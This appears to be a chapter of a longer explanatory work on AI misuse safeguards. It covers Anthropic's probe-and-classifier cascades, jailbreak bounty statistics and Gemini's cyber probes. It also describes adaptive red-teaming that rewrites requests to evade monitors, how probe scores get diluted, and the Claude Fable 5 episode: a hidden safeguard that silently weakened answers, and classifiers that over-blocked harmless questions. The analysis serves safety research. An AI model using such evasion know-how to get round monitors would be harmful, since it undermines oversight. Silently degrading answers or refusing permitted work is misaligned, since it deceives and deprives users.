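In the final version, the probe checks every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, the software runs a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

If the probe gives +1 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.8. The classifier can therefore override a slightly positive probe score, but it has less influence when the probe score is far from zero.

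Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems, with the cost of the older design set at 100:

| System | Relative compute | Refusals on real traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.01871 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.00885 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.00878 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.00505 |

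The figures for the last system come partly from a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. In a shadow deployment, a system normally judges real traffic without acting on its verdicts. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. As the probe itself costs almost nothing, the cost formula gives

0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055,

about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43. This matches the reported reduction from 27.8 to 3.5.

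The result on real traffic is strong evidence that the design uses little compute. With 5.5% of traffic passed on, it uses about 18 times less compute than running the Haiku classifier on everything. This figure is more useful than a larger reduction reported in the same paper, from a test on stored exchanges in which a similar cascade could beat the Haiku classifier with a hundredth of its compute.

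Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a total compute overhead of about 1% on traffic to Claude Opus 4. The same checks would add a larger percentage to a smaller model's compute, because the second-stage classifier needs just as much compute when the model it guards is smaller.

The reduction in refusals is less impressive. In the researchers' own table, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% with the older design to 0.05% with the final system, which refused more than either of the two before it. These comparisons are rough, since the traffic came from different periods. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% is the increase in refusals in the 2025 sample, when the classifiers covered only chemical weapons, and the 0.05% is the share of all traffic that the final system flagged.

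Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of the flags were correct. The 0.05% also averages over all users, most of whom never ask about chemistry or biology. A biochemist probably faces a much higher rate. Biology was enough of a problem on a later model, Claude Fable 5, that Anthropic cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, as it announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

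### How much harder it is to break

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and sent it about 198,000 queries. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to develop. Cunningham and colleagues describe the system as the most robust of the four, and its rate of 0.00505 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries is the lowest in their table.

The rates rest on very few events, however. If vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. For one observed event, the upper end of the 95% interval is the expected number U at which one or fewer events would occur only 2.5% of the time:

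exp(−U) × (1 + U) = 0.025, so U ≈ 5.57.

Dividing by 198,000 queries gives an upper limit of 28.1 per million. The same calculation for all four systems gives these results:

| System | Model guarded | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
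| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
| Final system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

All four intervals overlap, and the older design's rate of 18.7 lies well inside the final system's interval. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference. But if the final system and the older design were equally hard to break, the final system would still do at least this well about 15% of the time.

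The evidence for checking questions and answers together is somewhat stronger. The three systems that do this had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If the designs were equally robust, a gap at least that large in favour of the three systems would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The results are not good evidence that the final system is harder to break than the two before it. They do suggest that Anthropic got the checks to run on about one-fortieth of the computation the exchange classifier needed, without an obvious loss of robustness, which may be the more useful result.

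The intervals understate the true uncertainty. Several vulnerabilities may be variations on one idea, and so not independent. The number of queries is also an imperfect measure of effort. Participants averaged 114 queries an hour on the final system, and someone who sends many small variations adds far more to the total than someone who thinks for an hour and sends one.

The tests differed in other ways too. The systems guarded different models, as the table shows, but Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because earlier work found that robustness depends mostly on the classifiers. For the last two systems, they also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. The lower payments may have discouraged people from reporting attacks that worked on only six or seven questions, which count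 as high-risk vulnerabilities. But participants now received practice questions and the grading criteria, which should have made success easier. The published figures don't show which effect was larger.

Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a strategy that works on a majority of the target questions, but their claim that nobody found one rests on a stricter requirement of answers to all eight. The one vulnerability found in the final system let an attacker get answers to at least six, so it arguably meets their own definition.

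Even under the stricter test, finding no such jailbreaks in 198,000 queries is weak evidence that the newer design is harder to jailbreak. Participants found four in the older design. At that rate, one would expect 1.1 in 198,000 queries, with about a 32% chance of finding none.

The two-stage cascade did better on this measure, with none in 569,000 queries. At the older design's rate, a count of zero would occur only about 4% of the time. However, according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. A clean bounty result is therefore weak evidence of how well a system resists more skilled or better-equipped attackers. The paper reports no comparable expert attack on the final system, and it doesn't make clear whether the same experts tried to break it.

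The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has also found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute also reports progress, which it credits to additional layers of protection that include Constitutional Classifiers. For two leading systems released six months apart, the time experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. In February 2026, a month after Anthropic's paper, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

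Requiring hours of work can still hinder attackers, particularly if the operator is monitoring use. Someone who has to send thousands of queries will probably set off the classifiers many times before succeeding. Anthropic says it could investigate such accounts and update the classifiers, which it deliberately didn't do during its 2025 public demonstration. This protection is weaker if one person automates the search and others can reuse the result. It also depends on the surrounding software. During the 2025 bounty, an apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be the result of a programming error, which let text keep reaching the user after the classifier had flagged it.

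### What outsiders can check

The method behind Constitutional Classifiers is fairly transparent. The two papers explain how Anthropic makes the training data, give the formulas and report unfavourable results, such as the 44% refusal rate, so another company could build its own version. Anyone can read the sample constitution and dispute its contents, for instance whether a topic belongs on the harmless list.

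It is harder to find out what the classifiers in use will block. The published constitution covers only chemical weapons and dates from 2025. Sharma and colleagues left out some details for security reasons, and the 2026 paper includes no constitution. Anthropic has released only a redacted version of its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which argues that the company's protections against these weapons are adequate.

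Even the full rules would not show exactly what the classifiers flag because, unlike gpt-oss-safeguard, the classifiers don't receive their rules when they classify a message. They apply what they learned from the training examples, and this may differ from the written rules, as happened with Perspective.

Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, a help page for developers, warns that the filters may block text unrelated to weapons, such as commit hashes (the strings of letters and digits that identify versions of a program), because these resemble encoded text. It suggests sending blocked requests to the older Claude Sonnet 4 and says researchers with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption.

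The verdict is a number. The probe's formula fits on one line, but its inputs are many thousands of unnamed activations, so nobody can tell from the formula why the probe gave a particular verdict. The second-stage classifier doesn't write a rationale either.

Anthropic now tells users more when it blocks a response. An earlier version of *Handle streaming refusals*, its guide for developers, stated that a blocked response came with no refusal message. According to *Refusals and fallback*, which covers the company's newer models, the response now names a policy area, such as "bio", and adds a sentence of explanation, such as "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." Like Llama Guard's category codes, these fields identify only the topic of the problem, and both can be empty.

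On the same page, Anthropic says it charges customers for some requests that it refuses before producing any output, including those in the biology category, because these categories have few false positives. It doesn't publish the false positive rates, so customers can't check this claim.

Because the probe scores every token, Anthropic could show users roughly where in an exchange the score rose, without writing explanations. But there is a good security reason not to, because the scores would help criminals refine their attacks, as they helped government testers. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how Anthropic gave American and British testers direct access to classifier scores, detailed content policies and versions of Claude without safeguards. The testers found several universal jailbreaks, one of which led Anthropic to redesign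 the safeguards.

This arrangement gives a few trusted outsiders much better access than a published rulebook would, but everyone else learns the results mainly from Anthropic. Because the classifiers' weights are closed, independent researchers can't rerun the red-teaming on the same version. They also can't measure false positives on their own chemistry questions without paying for access to a system that may change. Anthropic could publish the false positive rate for ordinary chemistry and biology work, alongside the average for all traffic, without helping attackers.

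## Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to its Gemini models. These probes classify only the prompt, whereas Anthropic's probe has to classify Claude's answer while Claude is still writing it. The main difficulty is that a prompt can be about a million tokens long, enough for several code repositories, and the harmful request may be only one sentence of it.

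Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested such probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. They chose to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, partly because legitimate requests look so similar. For example, a student may ask how attackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach, or a developer may ask for code to be checked for weaknesses. Ordinary programming questions, which are far more common, also look somewhat similar.

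The researchers used nine test sets. Two contain ordinary requests, two contain legitimate security questions that resemble attacks, and five contain harmful requests. To make long prompts, they surrounded a short request with code from public repositories. The long harmless prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. They trained most of the probes on only 3,175 examples, none of which were long.

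### Why averaging fails

The simplest probe gives each token a score and averages the scores. If x(j) is the list of activations at token j, w is a list of learned weights and n is the number of tokens, then

mean score = (1/n) × Σ w · x(j).

Suppose that a 900,000-token prompt contains a 50-token request for help with an attack. Suppose too that the probe judges every token correctly, with +4 for harmful tokens and −4 for the rest. The average is

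(50 × 4 − 899,950 × 4) / 900,000 = −3.9996.

A completely harmless prompt would score −4. In practice, scores for harmless text vary by much more than 0.0004, so no threshold could separate the two prompts. In a 100-token prompt, the same passage would raise the average to 0.

An attention probe tries to avoid this by learning which tokens matter. It passes the activations through a small network to get a new list, y(j), and then computes

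attention score = Σ exp(q · y(j)) × (v · y(j)) / Σ exp(q · y(j)).

Here v · y(j) is the token's score and exp(q · y(j)) is its weight, with q and v learned in training. Suppose that each harmful token gets 150 times the weight of a harmless one. In a 1,000-token prompt, the 50 harmful tokens have 89% of the total weight, and the score is about +3.1. In the 900,000-token prompt, they have 0.8%, and the score is about −3.9. The probe works on short prompts but fails on long ones, even though each harmful token still gets 150 times the weight of a harmless one.

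The probe that the researchers selected for further experiments uses the same weights, but only within windows of ten tokens:

window score(t) = Σ exp(q · y(j)) × (v · y(j)) / Σ exp(q · y(j)), for j from t − 9 to t

final score = the highest window score in the prompt.

A window inside the harmful passage contains only harmful tokens, so it scores +4 however long the rest of the prompt is. (The selected probe runs ten versions of this calculation, called heads, each with its own q and v.)

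Taking the maximum creates the opposite risk, because a longer prompt gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm. If windows were independent and each had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the probe would wrongly flag 0.1% of 1,000-token prompts and 59% of 900,000-token ones. Real windows overlap, so the actual rates would differ. In the tests, a probe that used the highest-scoring token for each of 20 heads flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. The selected probe flagged 1.23% because it averages over ten tokens before taking the maximum, which has the same benefit as the averaging in Anthropic's probe.

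### The results

Kramár and colleagues compared the probes with Gemini models that read the whole prompt along with instructions for detecting misuse. The table gives the error rates for three probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash used in this way:

| | Mean probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | |
| Ordinary requests, short | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
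| Ordinary requests, long | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Security questions, short | 11.41% | 10.07% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Security questions, several turns | 8.20% | 3.28% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| **Harmful prompts missed** | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.69% | 9.98% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks | 99.13% | 87.88% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks over several turns | 63.32% | 35.91% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
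| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.40% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Adaptive red-teaming | 47.56% | 43.39% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| **Weighted error** | 6.18% | 3.53% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The mean and attention probes could recognise harmful requests, since they caught most short attacks, but dilution caused them to miss almost all of the long ones. The paper's table shows that the attention probe flagged no harmless long prompts and missed 88% of the long attacks, although the text states at one point that it flagged too many long prompts.

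The selected probe missed half as many long attacks as Flash, but this difference could be due to chance. All the percentages in that row are multiples of 1/231, so they seem to come from 231 prompts, with 7 missed by the selected probe and 14 by Flash. The gap between either of them and the two older probes is far too large to be due to chance.

The last row combines the nine error rates into one number. Averaging the rates within each group before weighting them reproduces the published figures:

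weighted error = (50 × A + 2 × B + 5 × C) / 57,

where A is the average false positive rate on ordinary requests, B is the same for security questions, and C is the average share of attacks missed. A false alarm on ordinary traffic therefore counts ten times as much as a miss, because attacks are rare and Google wants to avoid blocking ordinary users. For Flash, the calculation is

(50 × 0.5% + 2 × 16.9% + 5 × 11.5%) / 57 ≈ 2.04%.

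Flash beats the selected probe because it flags fewer ordinary requests and misses fewer attacks that are spread over several turns or written to evade detection. The selected probe is better on security questions, but these have little weight.

The paper's text makes stronger claims for the probes than its main table supports. It describes the selected probe as better than language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and a close variant as better than all of them. In the table, Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 2.21%, both beat every probe. The selected probe beats only the smallest model, Flash-Lite, which scored 3.71%.

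The claim may come from an earlier version of the weighted error, in which a miss counted a fifth as much. The selected probe's error by that measure was 0.88%, lower than Pro's 0.94% and Flash's 1.32%. The researchers changed the weights because the earlier ones led to thresholds that missed too many attacks. The selected probe missed 70% of the red-teaming prompts under those thresholds.

Even with the newer thresholds, if Google blocked everything the probe flagged, it would wrongly block 7,000 of every million ordinary requests at a false alarm rate of 0.7%. The ordinary requests in the test were all about programming, though, so the rate for other users is probably lower.

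The training settings may also have worsened the mean probe's results. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that the settings suited larger probes. On a separate collection of public data sets, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while an ordinary linear classifier from earlier research had 0.944. Better settings might have improved the mean probe's results on short prompts, but they would not have solved the dilution problem.

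### Training on long prompts

The researchers also trained an attention probe directly on long prompts. It missed only 1.34% of long attacks and had a weighted error of 2.38%, slightly better than the selected probe. But training it cost 22 times as much.

Most of the overhead comes from moving data. If a model has 4,096 activations per token and stores each in two bytes, the activations for a million-token prompt take up about 8 gigabytes. The data for the full set of long prompts didn't fit in the memory of the researchers' chips, so the software had to keep loading and unloading it.

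Probes that take little compute to train also let researchers try many designs. Kramár and colleagues generated and tested about 2,500 probes using AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. The best design also relied on taking a maximum over the tokens, and its weighted error of 2.53% was statistically indistinguishable from the selected probe's. A search on that scale would be much harder if every probe took 22 times as much compute to train.

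### Two thresholds

The selected probe and Flash make different mistakes, so the researchers combined them in a cascade with two thresholds:

- If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, allow the prompt.
- If it is at or above the upper threshold, flag the prompt.
- If it is in between, ask Flash and use its verdict.

With thresholds of −2 and +3, for example, Google's cascade allows a prompt that scores −5 and flags one that scores +6. Flash reads only prompts that score between the thresholds, such as +1, so it can't correct the probe's mistakes at either extreme. In Anthropic's final system, by contrast, everything the probe flags gets a second check.

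To choose the thresholds, the researchers start with a system that sends every prompt to Flash. They then use the probe's classification instead for the prompts with the lowest and highest scores, at each step making the change that adds the least error per Flash call avoided. Some of these changes reduce the total error, because the probe correctly classifies some prompts that Flash gets wrong.

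The best combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Pairing the probe with Flash also worked better than pairing it with Pro at every cost, even though the cost estimates excluded Pro's reasoning tokens.

The saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. The error bars are wide and overlap for most of the combinations. The researchers also found the best combination by trying different thresholds on the test data, which may have inflated the result. They consider this a minor problem because they varied only one parameter.

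Even the size of the saving is somewhat uncertain. The paper puts the share of prompts sent to Flash at 8% in one place and about 3% in another. If those prompts were of average length, the cost would be about a twelfth or a thirty-third of Flash's, not a fiftieth. The figures would be compatible if the prompts sent to Flash were shorter than average, since a million-token prompt costs far more to check than a short one. Either way, the cascade is much cheaper than running Flash on every prompt.

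### Adaptive red-teaming

For the adaptive red-teaming set, another model rewrote harmful requests to get them past the monitor. The selected probe missed 183 of the 431 rewritten requests (42.46%). Flash missed about half as many.

Rewriting could have made some requests harmless, in which case letting them through would be correct. To avoid counting these as successful attacks, an automated judge compared Gemini's answer with the answer that a version without safety training gave to the original request. An attack counted as successful only if Gemini's answer was at least as harmful, though the judge may have made mistakes.

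The rewriting model had only one attempt at each request, so an attacker who kept trying would probably succeed more often. Adding Flash would help only with prompts whose probe scores fell between the two thresholds.

Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they cite research suggesting that doing so may be impossible. Theorists have also studied this question for filters outside the model.

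### When the model changes

A probe is specific to one model, and even updating that model can stop the probe from working. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models, then changed the models without retraining the probes. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases, while fine-tuning reduced it that much in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method.

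An operator may not need new labelled examples to repair the probe. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and learned a mapping between their activations. This repaired all 111 damaged cases in the test, though the standard was lenient: a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC.

A probe's threshold can also stop working after a model update even if its AUROC stays high. If an update adds 2 to every score, the ranking and therefore the AUROC stay the same, but many harmless prompts that were just below the threshold now cross it. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then updated the models. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and at least halved in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, but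 the AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

To correct the false positive rate after an update, the operator can run a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and choose the threshold again. This brought the rate back to its target in the nine comparisons from the first phase of the study. Realigning the activations often did not restore the rate, even when it preserved the ranking. An operator may therefore need to realign the activations after an update and then reset the threshold.

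Moving a probe to an entirely different model is harder because the two models may not have the same number of activations. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each prompt by how far its activations are from those of several hundred fixed examples. The new model has to process the same examples once, and the old probe can then use the distances without new labels.

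On average, transferred probes kept at least 85% of their advantage over guessing. On BeaverTails, a set of safety prompts, the AUROC fell from 94.9 to 86.4 out of 100, and on ToxicChat it fell from 87.5 to 83.6. Losses of this size matter when the operator can tolerate only a few false alarms in a thousand. Some transfers failed even though a new probe would have worked on the same model. Training a new probe is still safer when labelled examples are available.

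### A score without a reason

Like Anthropic's probe, the selected probe can show roughly where the problem is. An operator could send a reviewer the ten-token window with the highest score instead of a prompt as long as several books. But the ten heads might give their highest scores to different windows, and the reviewer would still have to work out why the passage was a problem.

In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) found only a small benefit from giving a probe the model's original internal states, which might reveal something the text doesn't. They trained monitors to detect when a user's hint, or an instruction planted in a tool's output, had changed a model's answer. Some monitors could use the model's original computations, while others got only a replay of the conversation with different wording, formatting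 or instructions. The original computations raised the AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best replay.

These monitors were more complex than Google's probes and had a different task. If the result carries over to cyberattacks, most of what a probe detects is already in the prompt, and a separate model could get much the same information by reading the prompt again. The main advantage of a probe would then be that it takes little compute.

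A score also can't show which rule the prompt broke, or whether the score depended on a rule at all. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with written regulations. In one example, a company must delete personal data within 90 days but keeps it for 400. A guard model correctly flagged the violation, but it also flagged the same case after the researchers removed the rule or replaced it with an unrelated one. The detectors had learned what a violation usually looks like, so removing or swapping the rules didn't change the accuracy of any guard model tested or of the researchers' own probe.

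Google's probe receives no written rules, so it could not pass such a test. It learned what counts as a cyberattack from labelled prompts, so Google would have to relabel prompts and retrain the probe to apply a different policy.

### Classifiers built from interpretable features

Translating the activations into recognisable features first can make a probe's score easier to understand. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to do this by building a large dictionary of features and describing each list of activations as a combination of a few of them. For Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the dictionary has about 64,000 features per layer, and no more than 100 are active on any one token. Some features are easy to recognise, such as one that is active when the model writes in Chinese.

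The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) includes a toxicity classifier made from such features. The team ran 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts in each language through the model and calculated, for every feature f,

difference(f) = share of toxic texts in which f is active − share of clean texts in which f is active.

A feature active in 85% of toxic texts and 5% of clean ones would have a difference of 0.80. The team kept the features with the largest differences, up to a maximum of ten. The classifier flags a text if any of these features is active on any token.

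On 1,000 English texts, half of them toxic, this simple rule had an F1 score above 0.90. A program that flagged everything would have scored 0.67. Choosing the features using only a tenth of the data kept about 99% of the performance. Features chosen on English texts worked well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and especially poorly in Amharic.

Each flag can be traced to a specific feature, layer and token. An auditor could look up other texts that activate the feature and ask the operator to remove it if, for example, it responded to a dialect rather than to insults. A standard probe usually has no single part to check and remove.

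The classifier is not accurate enough to block messages on a large service. On a test set that is half toxic, an F1 score of 0.90 could mean that it misses 10% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. Its rule would also probably cause many false alarms on very long prompts because, as with the probes that take the highest-scoring token, one stray activation anywhere in the text is enough to flag it.

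Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, weight the features instead of treating them all equally. They take about 32 features from inside Qwen3Guard and give each token the score

risk(t) = Σ s(f) × a(f, t),

where a(f, t) is how active feature f is at token t, and s(f) is larger for features that separate unsafe texts from safe ones more reliably. The software stops the answer when the score passes a threshold. A reviewer can list how much each feature contributed. If a feature for threats has a weight of 0.8 and an activity of 5, it adds 4 to the score.

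NExT-Guard had an average F1 score of 90.8 on prompts and 84.3 on responses. The 8-billion-weight Qwen3Guard had 84.4 and 77.7, but these averages overstate NExT-Guard's advantage. Its lead on responses comes entirely from one test set, SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8 and Qwen3Guard scored 63.2. Qwen3Guard did better on the other two. On the Aegis prompts, Fang and colleagues report a score of 75.0 for Qwen3Guard, close to the Qwen team's own figure for its loose mode. In strict mode, the Qwen team reported 91.4, higher than NExT-Guard's 88.9. The results still suggest that a few dozen features can perform nearly as well as a full guard model, at least for the Qwen models used in most of the tests.

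To use this approach, an operator needs a sparse autoencoder for the model, and training one is much more work than training a probe. The features may also be less interpretable than the name suggests. Both teams chose features by how well they separated two sets of texts, without first establishing what the features meant. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a defence that also selects features without relying on their descriptions, and reports that using individual features to explain a model's behaviour "remains quite challenging". An operator would need to check what else activates a feature before giving its name as the reason for a block.

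## Claude Fable 5: hidden and visible safeguards

An operator can tell users when a guardrail has intervened, even if nobody can explain the guardrail's score. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with one safeguard that weakened certain answers without any sign to users. Researchers objected so strongly that Anthropic agreed to make the safeguard visible within two days. The model's other safeguards were visible from the start, but they blocked so many harmless questions that outside testers had trouble measuring what the model could do.

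### The release on June 9

Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend important software, and Fable 5 went to the general public. The two versions have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards.

In its launch post, Anthropic described classifiers for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing model). In Anthropic's own apps, if a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user sees a notice. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), developers who call the model directly get a refusal and a category instead, unless they have switched on this fallback.

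Anthropic chose broad classifiers so that it could release the model sooner. It sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus, whether or not they related to weapons. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after the release. The same question soon got a normal answer.

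Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. A session can include many requests, so the share of requests may have been much lower. If each request had a 0.5% chance of triggering a fallback and each session had ten requests, the share of sessions with at least one fallback would be

1 − 0.995^10 ≈ 4.9%.

The launch post gives no figure for how many of the fallbacks were mistakes.

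The evidence that the cyber classifiers stopped attacks came from tests that Anthropic ran or arranged. When nobody tried to evade the classifiers, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of cyberattack tasks. An external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Another outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single-turn requests, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. But UK AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

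### The hidden safeguard

Anthropic left a fourth safeguard out of the launch post and described it only in the 319-page system card. It applied to requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train one or designing AI chips. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quotes the original passage. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful through methods such as:

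- Prompt modification, which changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights to change how the model behaves.

Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable 5 could help other developers build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards or none. The company's terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and Anthropic argued that a technical restriction would stop those most willing to ignore the terms.

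Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That is 300 requests in a million, but they would not be spread evenly. If the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would weaken at least

0.03 / 0.1 = 30%

of their answers. The true share was probably lower, because organisations that develop AI are likely to send more requests than most.

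### The objections

Critics posted objections within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that they thought a tool should either do what a user asks or make clear that it won't.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, made this argument at length in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He considered the visible blocks on cybersecurity and biology frustrating but consistent, and within Anthropic's rights. But he called a model that automatically becomes less intelligent without notifying the user "categorically misaligned AI". He asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier and a visible fallback for this safeguard too, and thought the different treatment made it look like a way to protect the company's lead.

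Other critics objected to the restriction itself, which would remain even if users were notified. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier AI research while weakening it for everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about medical researchers whose projects involve AI development. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* quotes Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect, who took the restriction to mean that Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

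Anthropic disclosed that the safeguard existed but didn't mark the affected answers, which gave people a reason to doubt unaffected answers too. Anyone who got poor advice on training a model could wonder whether Fable 5 had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had weakened the answer. Anthropic estimated that 99.97% of requests were unaffected, but users couldn't confirm that a particular request was.

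### The reversal

On the evening of June 10, Anthropic announced that flagged requests about frontier development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like those about cybersecurity and biology. It apologised and called its original decision "the wrong tradeoff". The next day it revised the system card to match and added a note at the front that an earlier version had described a different safeguard.

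Willison also reproduces Anthropic's reason for hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard, because each notice shows them whether a request set it off. The safeguard therefore has to recognise many variations of a request, which takes time to develop. In the meantime, the company has to apply it more broadly, which blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly, and so release the model quickly with very few false positives. When it reversed the decision, a spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

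Lambert praised the quick change but thought that it didn't fully restore trust. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop restrictions on AI development altogether.

### Withdrawal and return

Two days after the reversal, Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an export control order, received on June 12, that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could not block only foreign nationals. It said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

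The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because the company's tests found that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could produce the same results. Anthropic was assessing its own product, though it says the government and Amazon helped to review the evidence.

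The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one technique, so it is weak evidence about others. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging but didn't publish a rate. The company also reported that testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

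### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless, and calls these requests a safety margin. It made the margin for Fable 5's cyber classifiers larger than for any earlier model.

A simple calculation shows why an operator might do this. Suppose that a classifier can estimate the probability p that a request is harmful, and that the operator considers one missed attack as bad as L wrongly blocked requests. Allowing the request has an expected cost of p × L, while blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − p. The operator should therefore block it when

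p × L > 1 − p, which means p > 1 / (1 + L).

The threshold is 50% if L is 1 and 1% if L is 99. At a 1% threshold, the operator will block some requests that are almost 99% likely to be harmless. Anthropic hasn't published its threshold, so these numbers are only an illustration.

A wide margin is easier to justify when flagged requests fall back to Opus, because a user who is wrongly flagged still gets an answer instead of a refusal. Each false alarm therefore does less harm, which makes L higher.

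The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a trick divides the classifier's estimated odds of harm by ten for any request. A request with a score of 5% would fall to about 0.5% and get through a threshold of 1%. One with a score of 90% would fall only to about 47%, and the classifier would still block it. With a threshold of 50%, the second request would get through too.

Anthropic's main argument for treating the June bypass as minor is that the bypass reached material inside the margin, which the classifiers were blocking only as a precaution. By the same argument, a report of a successful jailbreak isn't very informative until someone has established what the jailbreak unlocked.

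### The four categories of cyber use

After the model returned, Anthropic published a list of what the cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (trying to break into a system, often with its owner's permission), developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
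| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
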